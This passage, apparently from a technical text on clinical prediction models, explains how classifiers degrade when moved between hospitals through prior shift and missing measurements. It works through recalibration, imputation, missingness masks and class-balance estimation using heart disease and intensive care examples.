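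Brier skill compares the squared error of the predictions with the squared error of predicting the observed share of patients with the condition for everyone. A value of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and a negative value means they are worse than that baseline. The odds correction removed most of the error without using any Boston outcomes. Platt scaling reduced the average error to zero for every condition, and it helped most where the odds correction had left a sizeable error. The error left by the odds correction is partly real prior shift, because the correction used New York's shares instead of Boston's.

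For most conditions, Platt scaling, which refits the slope as well as the intercept, added little to the odds correction. After the odds correction, wall thickening had a slope of 0.79, well below the ideal of 1. Even so, its Brier skill was 0.063, compared with 0.066 after Platt scaling. But Otabor and colleagues fitted the Platt scaling to tens of thousands of patients with known outcomes, so their results do not show how well it would work with a small local sample.

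Adjusting only the intercept suits a small sample because it requires estimating just one number. In the example with the sicker patients, 100 local outcomes would put the factor between about 1.6 and 5.2. This range is wide, but it excludes the factor of 14 estimated without outcomes. For a rare disease, 100 patients may include only one or two cases, so the hospital needs a larger sample.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that detecting a changed class balance takes fewer outcomes than detecting concept shift, because the analyst needs to estimate only the share of sick patients, not how that share varies with the features. It also suggests sampling separately within important patient groups to make the estimate more precise. The analyst then has to weight each group by its actual size before refitting the intercept,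 or the sampling will itself introduce a prior shift.

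## What missing measurements do to a trained classifier

Missing measurements harm a classifier in more complicated ways than prior shift, which a hospital can correct with a single number. For example, a classifier trained at Cleveland that relies on the vessel count would have that count for only two of the 200 patients at Long Beach. For the other 198, the classifier has less information than it had at Cleveland. Its weights for the remaining features may also be wrong, because it learned them together with the weight for the missing one. A missing value may also mean something different at the two hospitals.

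### Lost information

Suppose two features are independent within each class, and each follows a bell curve whose average is one standard deviation higher among the sick than among the healthy. A classifier that uses both features has an AUC of 0.84, and a classifier that uses one has an AUC of 0.76. If one feature is missing for a random half of the patients, even the best possible classifier has an AUC of only 0.80.

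No method can recover the information lost when a hospital doesn't record a measurement. An imputed value is computed from the features the hospital did record, so it adds no new information about the patient. The best possible prediction is the probability of disease given the recorded features.

The loss is smaller if the features are correlated within each class. With a correlation of 0.5, the AUC is 0.79 with both features and 0.76 with one. An analyst can estimate the loss before moving the classifier by deleting the feature from the source data, retraining the classifier and comparing the AUCs.

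### Weights learned together with a missing feature

When a feature is missing, its overlap with other features reduces the loss of information but also makes the trained weights wrong. If two features have a correlation of 0.5, the full model gives each a weight of 0.67, because they partly repeat each other. A model built without the second feature would give the first a weight of 1. If the target hospital doesn't record the second feature and fills the gap with the source average, the classifier still gives the first feature a weight of 0.67.

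The classifier's predictions are then too close to the average risk. Suppose that half of patients are sick and that each feature averages 0 among the healthy and 1 among the sick. A patient with a value of 2.5 on the first feature has a predicted risk of 79% but an actual risk of 88%. At a value of -1.5, the predicted risk is 21% and the actual risk is 12%. The calibration slope is 1.5, whereas overfitting usually pushes it below 1.

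The ranking of patients doesn't change in this example, because only one feature remains. With a third feature that is as informative as the others but independent of them, the wrong weight does change the ranking, but it lowers the AUC only from 0.841 to 0.837.

Wrong weights can do far more harm than this, as in two examples of missingness shift from Zhou and colleagues. In both, the model predicts a number instead of a class, and the hospital enters each missing value as 0, which is also the feature's average. Error is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, so always guessing the average outcome gives an error equal to the outcome's variance.

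In one example, two features are exact copies of the same quantity, and the outcome is that quantity plus noise. A hospital's records could, for instance, have two columns for the same blood test, one for each laboratory that performs it. The source hospital nearly always fills in the second column and rarely the first, while the target hospital does the opposite. A model trained at the source hospital therefore puts almost all its weight on a column that is nearly always empty at the target.

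Suppose that the quantity and the noise each have a variance of 1, so guessing the average gives an error of 2. If each hospital's usual column is missing for 10% of its patients and the other column for 90%, the source model has an error of 1.73 at the target, compared with 1.10 for a model fitted there. If the rates are 1% and 99%, the source model's error is 1.97. As the pattern becomes more extreme, the source model's error approaches 2, but almost none of this loss comes from missing information, because nearly every target patient has one copy of the test.

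In the other example, the source model does worse than guessing. With numbers filled in, the features and the outcome are

X2 = -3 × X1 + noise

Y = 3 × X1 + X2 + noise

where X1 and both noise terms have a variance of 1. As a rough medical parallel, X1 could be the dose of a blood pressure drug, which is higher in patients with worse heart disease, and X2 the blood pressure that the drug lowers. The source hospital records both, and its model learns the correct weights of 3 and 1. The target hospital never records X1, so the model's prediction there is simply X2.

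Substituting the first equation into the second cancels the effects of X1, so Y is the sum of two noise terms and has a variance of 2. The source model's error at the target is 10, five times the error of guessing the average. The best weight for X2 alone is 0.1, not 1. In the medical parallel, low blood pressure is a good sign only if the doctor knows that the patient isn't taking a large dose of the drug.

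If the weights are b for X1 and c for X2, and X2 falls by b/c for each unit of X1, the error is (b² + 1) / (c² + 1) times the variance of the outcome. This ratio has no upper limit. Exact cancellation is unlikely in real patients, but medical records often contain both a treatment and the measurement it is meant to correct.

### When a recorded mask is enough

Zhou and colleagues' result that a recorded mask can turn missingness shift into covariate shift has a short proof. Let C be the features that the hospital records for every patient, and suppose that the probability of each mask M depends only on C. Write R for all the values recorded for a patient, including C. Then

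P(Y, R, M) = P(M | C) × P(Y, R)

P(R, M) = P(M | C) × P(R)

Dividing the first line by the second gives

P(Y | R, M) = P(Y | R)

Only the term P(M | C), which describes the hospital's recording habits, differs between the hospitals, and it cancels. Patients with the same recorded values and the same mask therefore have the same risk at either hospital.

The slope of the ST segment in Budapest seems to come close to meeting this condition. Staff left the slope blank almost only for patients without ST depression, and they recorded the depression itself. A blank slope should therefore add little information for a classifier that already uses ST depression.

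*Robust prediction under missingness shifts* (Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result under a weaker condition. The best predictor stays the same if, at both hospitals, the chance that a value is missing depends only on data the hospital recorded. A laboratory that runs a second test only after an abnormal first result would meet this condition, even if some patients never had the first test.

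The proof fails if the chance that a measurement is missing depends on its value or on the outcome. Doctors often order a test because a patient looks ill, and the record may contain no measure of how ill the patient looked. The chance that a measurement is recorded then depends on something outside R, so it no longer cancels.

Even where the proof holds, the classifier must have learned from patients with similar missing measurements. Cleveland's file has only six missing entries, so a classifier trained there has almost no examples of patients without a vessel count, and adding the mask as a feature cannot supply them. Zhou and colleagues' second example has the same problem, because the source hospital has no missing measurements. The number of possible masks also doubles with each feature, so the 13 features in the heart disease data give 8,192 possible masks, far more than the number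 of patients.

### Zeros that hide missing values

If a hospital stores missing values as 0, the classifier receives no mask showing which values are missing. Patients with a recorded 0 then include both those whose true value is 0 and those whose value is missing. The proportion of each changes with the missing rate, so the average risk among patients with a 0 changes too.

Medical records can miss a large share of vaccinations. In the COVID-19 vaccination records that Zhou and colleagues examined, 40.5% of adults were marked as vaccinated, but the region's vaccination rate was at least 75.7%. If the provider's patients were typical of the region, at least 46% of the vaccinated patients had no record of it, and at least 59% of the patients with a blank entry were vaccinated.

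Zhou and colleagues ask what would happen if the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 80% of patients are vaccinated, and that the risk of a severe infection is 2% for vaccinated patients and 10% for unvaccinated patients.

| | Half of vaccinations recorded | All vaccinations recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Patients marked as vaccinated | 40% | 80% |
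| Their risk | 2% | 2% |
| Patients with a blank entry | 60% | 20% |
| Their risk | 4.7% | 10% |

A classifier trained before the new form predicts a 4.7% risk for patients with a blank entry, less than half their actual risk after the change. The patients and the effect of the vaccine are the same, but the probability of the outcome given the recorded features has changed.

An analyst cannot work out the missing rate from such records alone. If 25% of patients have a 1 for some condition, half of all patients may have the condition and the hospital missed half of them, or a quarter may have it and the hospital missed none. In the vaccination example, regional figures from outside the hospital system revealed the discrepancy. The Swiss cholesterol values are easier to handle because the analyst can mark every impossible zero as missing. That doesn't work for yes/no features, where 0 is a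 legitimate value.

Zhou and colleagues derive corrections that need only the ratio of the two hospitals' recording rates, which an analyst can estimate from the share of nonzero values at each. They assume that gaps occur at random and that the hospitals have the same kind of patients. The corrections worked in tests on simulated gaps but not in a test on death predictions at two eICU hospitals. The software that prepared the data had converted every measurement to yes/no features, so a 0 could mean "no" or "not measured".

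| AUC at the target | Moving to hospital 1 | Moving to hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained at the target | 0.713 | 0.601 |
| Source model, uncorrected | 0.593 | 0.576 |
| Source model, corrected by formula | 0.540 | 0.556 |
| Source model, retrained with added gaps | 0.555 | 0.511 |
| All zeros treated as missing and imputed | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Both corrections reduced the AUC. Imputing every zero was worse still, because only ones remained in the data, so the imputation method replaced every zero with a 1. Zhou and colleagues point out that the two hospitals probably also had different patients, and that doctors may have chosen tests according to the patient's condition. Either would violate the assumptions behind the corrections.

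### Why the absence of a test predicts the outcome

In a hospital, measurements are rarely missing at random. Doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about, so a missing test often means that nobody was worried about the patient. Missingness is informative when adding it to the recorded values improves the prediction of the outcome.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated within a year. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they compared the three-year survival of patients who had the test with that of patients who didn't, ignoring the test's result and adjusting for age, sex and race. Having the test predicted survival for 233 of the tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die, and for the other 22 they were less likely to. The 22 include cholesterol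 and prostate tests, which these hospitals ordered at routine check-ups.

Agniel and colleagues found that for 118 of 174 tests, the hour, the weekday and the interval since the previous test together predicted survival better than the result did. Three-year survival was 85.4% for patients with a normal white blood cell count taken at 4 am. For counts taken at 4 pm, it was 93.0% when the result was abnormally low and 91.4% when it was abnormally high. Doctors generally order blood tests in the middle of the night only for patients who are already very ill.

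These comparisons used one type of test at a time, so the timing of a test also reflected patients' diagnoses and symptoms. A full clinical model would already include those, so timing would probably add less to it. Agniel and colleagues also warn that a model built on testing habits might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied, because habits differ elsewhere.

Knowing whether staff ordered tests can still improve a model that already has good features. *Preserving Informative Presence*, a study of early warning scores for hospital patients, started with a model based on age and five vital signs. Adding one yes/no feature for whether staff had ordered laboratory tests, without any of the results, raised the AUC from 0.831 to 0.849. This gain of 0.018 is about half the average loss in AUC when intensive care models are used at a new hospital, so a developer who looks only at source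 data has a good reason to include the feature.

A missing value can also be a sign of a worse outcome. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of predicting a severe brain injury from whether a patient takes blood thinners. Patients with a severe injury are often unable to name their medications, so a blank entry is evidence of a severe injury. Any entry, even "no blood thinners", is evidence against one, because it suggests that the patient could answer.

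Catoire and colleagues distinguish two probabilities that a classifier might estimate: the risk given the recorded values, P(Y | R), and the risk given both the recorded values and the mask, P(Y | R, M). If missingness is informative, the two differ, and P(Y | R, M) is more accurate at the source hospital. It is also easier to learn, because every patient in the training data comes with a mask. Learning P(Y | R) requires assumptions about the unrecorded values, but a correct estimate of it remains valid at a hospital with different recording habits.

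Leaving the mask out of the features isn't enough to obtain P(Y | R). Suppose a developer trains the brain injury classifier only on patients whose medications are known. The classifier learns the risk among patients who could answer, which is lower than the risk among all patients taking the same medications. If the target hospital looks up prescriptions in a national database, its records also include the medications of unconscious patients, and the classifier underestimates their risk. Filling gaps with a constant doesn't remove the mask either, since a flexible model can learn to recognize the constant.

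Missing values can distort a classifier's test at a new hospital as well as its training. *Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index* describes a model for sepsis patients that was developed on MIMIC data and needs many laboratory values. At a second hospital, only 328 of 722 otherwise eligible patients had enough of these values. The investigators had to exclude the other 394, who were less sick and died less often, so the test gives little evidence of how the model would perform on them.

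### How a useful mask can mislead at the target

In an example with invented numbers, 100 of every 1,000 patients die at each of three hospitals. At the source hospital, doctors order a lactate test when they are worried about a patient. Hospital A includes lactate in the blood tests that almost every patient has on admission. Hospital B measures lactate in its sickest patients with a bedside device, and those results never reach the database.

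| | Source | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate recorded, patients who die | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Lactate recorded, patients who survive | 180 of 900 | 855 of 900 | 360 of 900 |
| Actual risk with a recorded lactate | 31% | 10% | 5% |
| Actual risk without one | 3% | 10% | 13% |
| Average prediction from the source's mask | 10% | 29% | 13% |
| AUC of heart rate alone | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
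| AUC of heart rate and mask | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

The average prediction comes from a classifier that uses only the mask, so it gives every patient a risk of either 31% or 3%. The last two rows add heart rate. Its mean differs between the classes by one standard deviation at every hospital, and within each class it is unrelated to whether a patient was tested. At the source hospital, adding the mask raises the AUC from 0.76 to 0.89, so a developer would almost certainly keep it.

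At hospital A, nearly every patient has a recorded lactate and therefore gets the high-risk value. This adds nearly the same amount to everyone's log-odds, so the average prediction is almost three times the actual risk. The ranking hardly changes, so the AUC is only slightly lower than without the mask. Refitting the intercept would fix most of the problem.

The damage at hospital B is worse but harder to notice, because the average prediction is only 3 points too high. The classifier lowers the predicted risk of the sickest patients because their lactate is missing. Its AUC falls to 0.58, and refitting the intercept would not raise it.

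The heart disease data contain a real example like hospital A. In Budapest, 73 of the 104 patients with a recorded ST slope had heart disease (70%), compared with 33 of the 190 without one (17%). A classifier trained there on this mask alone would predict a 70% risk for every Cleveland patient, because Cleveland recorded the slope for all of them, but only 46% had the disease. A classifier that also used ST depression would probably give the mask much less weight, because ST depression explains most of the missing slopes.

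A new recording rule can cause the same problem within one hospital. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), which concerns bloodstream infections from central lines, notes that nurses often record nothing when a routine check finds no problem. A blank entry is then a good sign. If the hospital begins requiring nurses to tick a box for every check, blanks may lose that meaning.

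Recent evidence from real hospitals confirms that overall results can hide errors linked to missing measurements. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi) studied a method that gives each patient a set of possible outcomes instead of a single prediction. The sets were meant to contain the true outcome for 90% of patients. In GOSSIS, a multi-hospital intensive care dataset, they did so overall, but for only 82% of a group of patients with few missing values. Patients with few missing values have had the most tests, so this group probably includes many of the sickest.

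### How much of the loss comes from missingness

The damage from missing measurements is hard to isolate, because hospitals that record different measurements usually treat different patients too. Jeanselme and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing weekday and weekend admissions within one hospital. They trained neural networks on weekday patients to predict survival, tested them on weekend patients, and compared their performance with that of networks trained on weekend patients. They measured discrimination with the C-index, a version of the AUC for survival times.

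| | Average loss in C-index | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Test results in order, gaps ignored | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| Same, with the mask and time since the last test | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Latest results only | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Latest results and number of tests | 0.017 | 0.010 |

Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring testing habits makes a model less transportable. The differences in the table are too small to support that conclusion, since all are smaller than the standard deviations. The results also do not support the common belief that leaving testing habits out makes a model safer to move. Moving a model between hospitals could produce larger differences, because testing habits probably vary more between hospitals than between weekdays and weekends at one hospital.

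Models can fail at new hospitals mainly for reasons other than missing measurements. *When Validation Fails* (2025) describes models trained on MIMIC to predict blood pressure and tested on 1,060 eICU patients. It measures performance by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average, and negative for worse ones. The full model, with imputed values for features that eICU lacked, had an R² of -0.024 on the eICU patients. A second model used only features available in both databases, so it needed no such imputation, but its R² still fell from 0.214 on MIMIC patients to -0.115 on eICU patients.

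The study concludes that the imputed features were not the main cause of the failure. The second model had a lower R² than the full model but a smaller typical error (17.3 mmHg compared with 18.7). These results can't both come from the same set of blood pressures, so the two models can't be ranked. Still, neither model did better than predicting the average for everyone, and features missing from eICU can't explain the second model's failure.

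## Choosing how to handle missing measurements

When a target hospital lacks some of a classifier's features, it can estimate the missing values or use a classifier built to work without those features. The methods differ in whether they correct the weights of the remaining features and whether they rely on a missing value meaning the same thing at the training and target hospitals.

### Filling the gaps

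The simplest method replaces each missing value with the source average. The target hospital needs only a list of averages, but the method leaves the trained weights unchanged. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.5, a patient with a value of 2.5 on the only recorded feature got a predicted risk of 79% instead of 88%. Such errors become more frequent as the missing rate rises.

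A predictive imputation model estimates the missing value from the patient's other features. It is usually a regression fitted to source patients who have all the measurements. In the two-feature example the regression is

estimated X2 = 0.5 + 0.6 × (X1 - 0.5)

The patient with an X1 of 2.5 now gets an X2 of 1.7 instead of 0.5, and the predicted risk rises to 89%, which is almost exactly right. This kind of imputation corrects most of the error in the weights because it uses X1 to estimate the missing X2.

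To use the source hospital's imputation model, the target hospital needs the model's equations and the features they rely on. If several features are missing together, as with the 53 Long Beach patients who have no exercise test results, it needs equations that work without any of them. The equations still hold when more values are missing, provided that the features relate to each other in the same way at both hospitals and the chance of a gap depends only on recorded data. The method fails if doctors skip a test because a patient looks well, since the equation gives that patient the average value for patients with the same recorded features.

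Refitting the imputation model on target patients lets it adapt to different relationships between the features. This requires no outcomes, but it does require enough target patients who have the measurement. Long Beach recorded the number of vessels for two patients, too few for any regression, and a thallium scan for 34, who may not have been typical. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* advises researchers to assess whether to impute a feature at all if a hospital recorded it for no patients.

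### Matching the method in training, testing and use

Developers have to handle missing values when they train and test a classifier, and hospitals have to handle them when they use it. The method often differs between these three stages. *Overcoming Missing Data*, by Ren, Fan and colleagues, reviewed 51 studies of models that predict cardiovascular disease in people with type 2 diabetes, and concluded that researchers pay too little attention to missing data when they test models.

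The usual recommendation for medical research is multiple imputation. It draws several plausible values at random for each missing measurement, fits the model to each completed dataset and averages the coefficients. The imputation model normally includes the outcome, because the outcome helps predict the missing measurement. A hospital using the classifier doesn't know the outcome yet, so it cannot impute in the same way.

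Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022) simulated the consequences in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*. Each dataset had 10,000 patients, half for training and half for testing, and two features with a correlation of 0.4. Between 10% and 75% of the values of one feature were missing, and 10% of patients had the outcome. They ran each of 864 combinations of settings 200 times.

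If the hospital would also have missing measurements, predictions were much better calibrated when the developer left the outcome out of the imputation model both in training and in use. In that case, a single regression estimate performed about as well as multiple imputation. If the hospital would record every measurement, multiple imputation with the outcome was the best way to fill in the training data.

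Single regression imputation performed badly whenever it included the outcome. The two-feature example shows why. With the outcome included, the imputation equation becomes

estimated X2 = 0.5 × X1 + 0.5 × Y

For every training patient with a gap, X2 - 0.5 × X1 is therefore exactly 0 if the patient is healthy and 0.5 if the patient is sick. The classifier can learn to infer the outcome from the imputed value, but this is useless for new patients. Multiple imputation avoids this problem by adding random variation to each estimate.

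Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, went further by letting the reason for the missing values change between training and testing. They simulated 600 scenarios, each with 100,000 training patients, 100,000 test patients and 100 runs. Sick patients made up 20% of the total, and 10%, 20% or 50% of one feature's values were missing. For each combination of methods, they measured how much worse the classifier performed in use than the true model, and how far its test performance differed from its performance in use.

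If the hospital would record every feature when using the classifier, multiple imputation that included the outcome worked best for both training and testing. Every method failed when the chance that a value was missing depended on both the value itself and the outcome. If the hospital would have missing values, only using the same method in training, testing and deployment was generally reliable. Refitting the imputation model on the test data reduced the errors caused by a change in why values were missing, but did not eliminate them.

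The bias in the test results depended mainly on how the testers, rather than the developers, filled in missing values. When testers include the outcome in multiple imputation, they estimate how a classifier would perform if nothing were missing. In the earlier example, where a feature was missing for half of the patients, such a test would report an AUC of about 0.84, although no classifier could exceed 0.80 with those values missing.

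This result is partly true by definition, because Tsvetanova and colleagues defined bias as the difference from a test that uses the hospital's own method, which therefore always has zero bias. They also assumed that the test patients come from the hospital where doctors will use the classifier and that only the missing measurements change. The simulations therefore show that mismatched methods do harm, but they don't show that matching the methods is enough when a classifier moves to a different hospital.

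They then repeated the comparison on 6,600 lung surgery patients from Manchester and Liverpool, 204 of whom died within 90 days. A measure of lung function was missing for 18% of the patients. Tests with regression imputation and with multiple imputation gave similar results, while filling gaps with averages or dropping incomplete patients gave quite different ones. The registry had removed every feature with more than 20% missing, so these results provide little evidence about gaps as large as those at Long Beach.

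Tsvetanova and colleagues advise developers to decide first how hospitals will handle gaps, and then to choose a matching method for development. A hospital testing someone else's classifier should fill gaps the same way it will in use, even if the developer did something else. For classifiers that must accept incomplete records, they recommend regression imputation or separate models for each set of features, because multiple imputation is hard to run for one new patient at a time. The developers of QRISK, a widely used model of cardiovascular risk, did not follow this advice. They used multiple imputation that included the outcome, but in use the model's gaps are filled with averages. Tsvetanova and colleagues suggest that such a tool should ideally have two versions, one for complete and one for incomplete records.

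### Masks and separate models

A developer can instead add the missingness mask to the classifier's inputs. The target hospital's records must then distinguish missing values from real ones. In a plain logistic regression, a mask entry adds a fixed amount to the log-odds whenever the measurement is missing. This can capture what a missing measurement indicates about the outcome at the source hospital, but the other features keep the same weights whether or not the measurement is missing. Tree ensembles and neural networks can also learn to use the other features differently when the measurement is missing, if the source hospital has enough such patients.

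In most of the simulations by Sisk and colleagues, masks made little difference. They helped when sick patients were more likely to have missing measurements and the same gaps would occur when the hospital used the classifier. The classifier then performed better than one with complete data, because the gaps were evidence about the outcome.

The same masks did harm when the hospital later recorded every value. In one simulated setting, 10% of patients are sick, half of all values are missing, and the odds that a value is missing are 2.7 times as high for sick patients as for healthy ones. Only about 6% of patients with a recorded value are then sick. If the hospital starts recording every value, a classifier that has learned this from the mask would predict an average risk of about 6%, even though 10% of patients are still sick.

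Separate models, also called pattern sub-models, avoid imputation. The developer fits one classifier for each set of recorded features, using only the source patients with exactly that set, and the hospital uses the classifier that matches each patient's record. This gives the recorded features suitable weights and also captures what a missing measurement implies about a patient at the source. As with masks, that implication may not hold at the target. The method also needs source patients with the same measurements missing as the target patients. Cleveland has only about four patients without a vessel count, too few to fit a sub-model for Long Beach.

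A developer can avoid this problem by fitting each sub-model to all source patients who have the required features, even if the hospital also recorded other features for them. A sub-model without the vessel count could be fitted to nearly all 303 Cleveland patients. Its weights would suit the remaining features, and its predictions would not depend on whether the vessel count was missing.

### Hiding features during training

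If the target never records a feature, hiding it from the classifier simply means retraining without it. If the target records it for some patients, the developer can hide a random share of the source values so that the missing rates match. Zhou and colleagues calculate the share to hide as

share to hide = 1 - recording rate at target / recording rate at source

If the recording rate is 90% at the source and 45% at the target, the developer hides half of the recorded values in the source data so that the classifier learns weights that suit the target's gaps. Zhou and colleagues prove that in linear regression, random gaps act as a penalty on large weights once the analyst divides each feature by its recording rate. The penalty is proportional to m / (1 - m), where m is the missing rate, so it is nine times as strong at 90% missing as at 50%.

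The developer needs the source data and the target's recording rates, but not the target's outcomes. If a hospital stores gaps as 0, the developer can use the share of nonzero values in place of the recording rate. The developer hides values at random, so the classifier does not learn from them to treat a gap as evidence about the patient.

A developer can hide source values to match a target that records fewer, but cannot create values that the source never recorded. If the target later records more or fewer values, a classifier without a mask needs retraining. When gaps are random, a flexible classifier that takes the mask as input can work across a range of missing-value rates.

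For linear models that predict a number, Zhou and colleagues also derive a correction that requires no hiding and works in both directions. The weights of a linear regression depend on two sets of averages:

weights = (average products of the features with each other)⁻¹ × (average products of the features with the outcome)

The analyst can calculate the first set from the target's features alone. The second set requires outcomes, so it has to come from the source. If gaps are random and stored as 0, recording a feature half as often halves its average product with the outcome. The analyst therefore multiplies each source average by

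recording rate at target / recording rate at source

and solves for the new weights. The main formula in the paper has a misprint here, with 1 minus this ratio in its place, but the derivation in the appendix gives the correct version.

In the earlier example with two columns for the same blood test, each hospital's usual column was missing for 10% of patients and the other for 90%. The ratios are 9 for the target's usual column and 1/9 for the other. The source weights of 0.11 and 0.99 become 0.99 and 0.11, which are the best weights for the target. The error falls from 1.73 to 1.10.

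Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on public datasets with artificial outcomes and values removed at random. The table shows the error on a dataset of bank customers as a share of the outcome's variance, averaged over settings in which the target had more missing values than the source.

| | Linear regression | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at the target | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| Source model, unchanged | 0.371 | 0.305 |
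| Source model, trained with hidden values | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| Source model, corrected by formula | 0.339 | not applicable |

Both methods removed nearly all of the avoidable error. On the other two datasets, however, hiding values did not improve gradient boosting. Hiding sometimes did harm when the target recorded some features more often than the source. In a simulation of the two-column example, it left about 81% of the training patients with neither copy of the test and more than doubled gradient boosting's error.

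The formula can also fail badly when its assumptions do not hold. In the eICU test described earlier, both corrections lowered the AUC, and the formula roughly tripled the squared error of the predictions in both directions.

### Modelling how doctors order tests

Jeanselme and colleagues developed DeepJoint, a neural network that learns to predict the recording process as well as the outcome. It processes, in time order, the laboratory results from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care, along with the mask and the time since the previous tests. It combines these data into one internal summary, which it uses to predict how long the patient will survive, when the next tests will take place and which of 21 tests they will include. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the errors on all three tasks.

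Jeanselme and colleagues expect a summary that must also predict test orders to depend less on details that matter only for predicting survival at the source hospital. They support this with a theorem that training a network on more tasks makes it less sensitive to very small changes in its inputs, but they acknowledge that differences between medical settings are unlikely to be that small.

They tested the idea in the weekday and weekend comparison described earlier, using records of 31,692 patients from one hospital. The table shows how much the C-index fell from weekdays to weekends.

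| | 7 days | 30 days | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJoint | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| Mask and time since last test as inputs only | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| Gaps ignored | 0.032 | 0.020 | 0.016 |

DeepJoint's overall result is the same as that of a network that receives the same inputs but predicts only survival. Its largest advantage over that network is 0.008, smaller than the standard deviations of 0.009 to 0.017. The measure also ignores the sign of the difference, so a network that improved after the move would count as having lost performance.

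DeepJoint needs the mask and the time of every test at the target hospital, but it needs no target data for training, so it cannot learn that a missing test means something different there. If the target's sickest patients have no recorded lactate, as at hospital B in the earlier example, the network would still apply the pattern it learned at the source hospital.

### When the class balance changes too

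The estimators of class balance assume that a classifier's sensitivity and false positive rate are the same at both hospitals, and missing features can change both. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20 at Cleveland. In Switzerland, where 93.5% of patients have the disease, missing features cut the sensitivity to 0.60 and leave the false positive rate unchanged. The share of patients with a positive result is

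0.60 × 0.935 + 0.20 × 0.065 = 57.4%

and the confusion-matrix method estimates the share with disease as

(0.574 - 0.20) / (0.80 - 0.20) = 62%

A correction based on this estimate would multiply the odds by 2 instead of 17, so a prediction of 30% would become 46% instead of 88%.

If the gaps are random, the analyst can avoid this error by hiding the same features from held-back Cleveland patients before measuring the sensitivity. The sensitivity measured in Cleveland would then also be 0.60, and the estimate would be (0.574 - 0.20) / (0.60 - 0.20), or 93.5%.

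Handling missing values before class balance can also go wrong, because an imputation model depends on the class balance. In the two-feature example, the source model estimates an X2 of 0.20 for a patient with an X1 of 0. A model refitted where 93.5% of patients are sick estimates 0.44, even though the features have the same distribution within each class, because sick patients tend to have higher values. If the analyst then also adjusts the odds for the new class balance, the higher prevalence counts twice. The extra error is modest here, about 17% in the odds, but it would be larger for a feature that separates the classes more strongly.

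Missing rates can also depend on the class balance. Budapest recorded the slope of the ST segment for 69% of patients with heart disease and 16% of those without, which is 35% overall. A hospital with the same recording rate in each group but the Swiss prevalence would record it for 65% of its patients. An analyst who compared only the missing rates would wrongly conclude that the staff had different recording habits.

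Wang and colleagues published a method in August 2026 that handles the two changes in a fixed order. It is for hospitals that lack whole blocks of data, such as scans or radiology reports, and it requires one reference block that every hospital records.

1. Estimate the target's class balance from the reference block.
2. Weight the source patients so that each source has that class balance.
3. Learn how each source's other blocks relate to the reference block, and convert them to a common scale based on the target's patients.
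4. Estimate likelihood ratios on that scale, estimate the class balance again from all the blocks, and combine the two by Bayes' rule.

The weighting comes before the conversion because the relationships between blocks depend on the class balance, as in the imputation example. The method still assumes that the features within each class have the same distribution at every hospital, apart from differences in scale that the conversion can remove.

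Wang and colleagues tested it on predicting whether kidney cancer would return within a year of surgery at Mass General Brigham. The source data covered 5,674 patients from 2000 to 2016, in three groups with different blocks missing. The target data covered 379 patients from 2017 to 2022, with no blocks missing. Cancer returned in 18% of source patients and 26% of target patients.

| | New method | Gradient boosting |
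|---|---|---|
| Error in average prediction, in points | 0.2 | 8.5 |
| Brier skill | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average precision | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The new method improved the probabilities but not the ranking. The study did not correct gradient boosting for class balance, so the comparison does not show whether a simple odds correction would have done as well. Physicians confirmed the outcomes of only 18 target patients, and an algorithm supplied the rest. The study also tested the model across time periods within one health system, not across hospitals.

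This method is for sources with missing measurements and a target with complete data, the reverse of a move from Cleveland to Long Beach. But its first step also applies to the heart disease data, because all four centres recorded age, sex and chest pain for every patient. Sex is a poor choice for estimating class balance because Long Beach has so few women for reasons other than its class balance. With code 4 chest pain as the test, the confusion-matrix method estimates that about 35% of patients in Budapest have heart disease (the actual share is 36%) and about 80% at Long Beach (actually 75%). For Switzerland it gives just under 110%, which is impossible. Samples this small could produce all three errors by chance. The estimates for Budapest and Long Beach are much closer to the actual shares than those from the average predictions of the 1989 Cleveland model.

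A hospital with outcomes for some of its own patients can choose a method for handling missing values and then refit the classifier's intercept, so it doesn't need to separate the two changes. The choice of method still matters because refitting the intercept does not improve the classifier's ranking of patients.

| Situation at the target | Suggested method |
|---|---|
| A feature is almost never recorded, and the source data are available | Retrain on the source data without it |
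| A feature is almost never recorded, and retraining is impossible | Use the source's imputation equations, or source averages if there are none |
| Gaps depend only on recorded features | Use regression imputation in training, testing and use |
| Gaps are random but more common than at the source | Hide source values during training |
| Gaps reflect doctors' judgment, with similar habits at both hospitals | Add the mask or use separate models |
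| Gaps reflect doctors' judgment, with different or unknown habits | Leave out the mask and test on local outcomes before use |
| Gaps are stored as 0 | Restore the mask where 0 is an impossible value |
| Class balance has changed too | Estimate it from features recorded at both hospitals, or refit the intercept on local outcomes |

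## Changed feature values, changed definitions and how to find the cause of a loss

A classifier can perform worse at a target hospital even if that hospital records every measurement and has the same class balance as the source hospital. Its patients may have different feature values (covariate shift), or the same values may correspond to a different risk (concept shift). The two shifts need different repairs, and distinguishing them often requires more than the target's features.

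### When different patients do no harm

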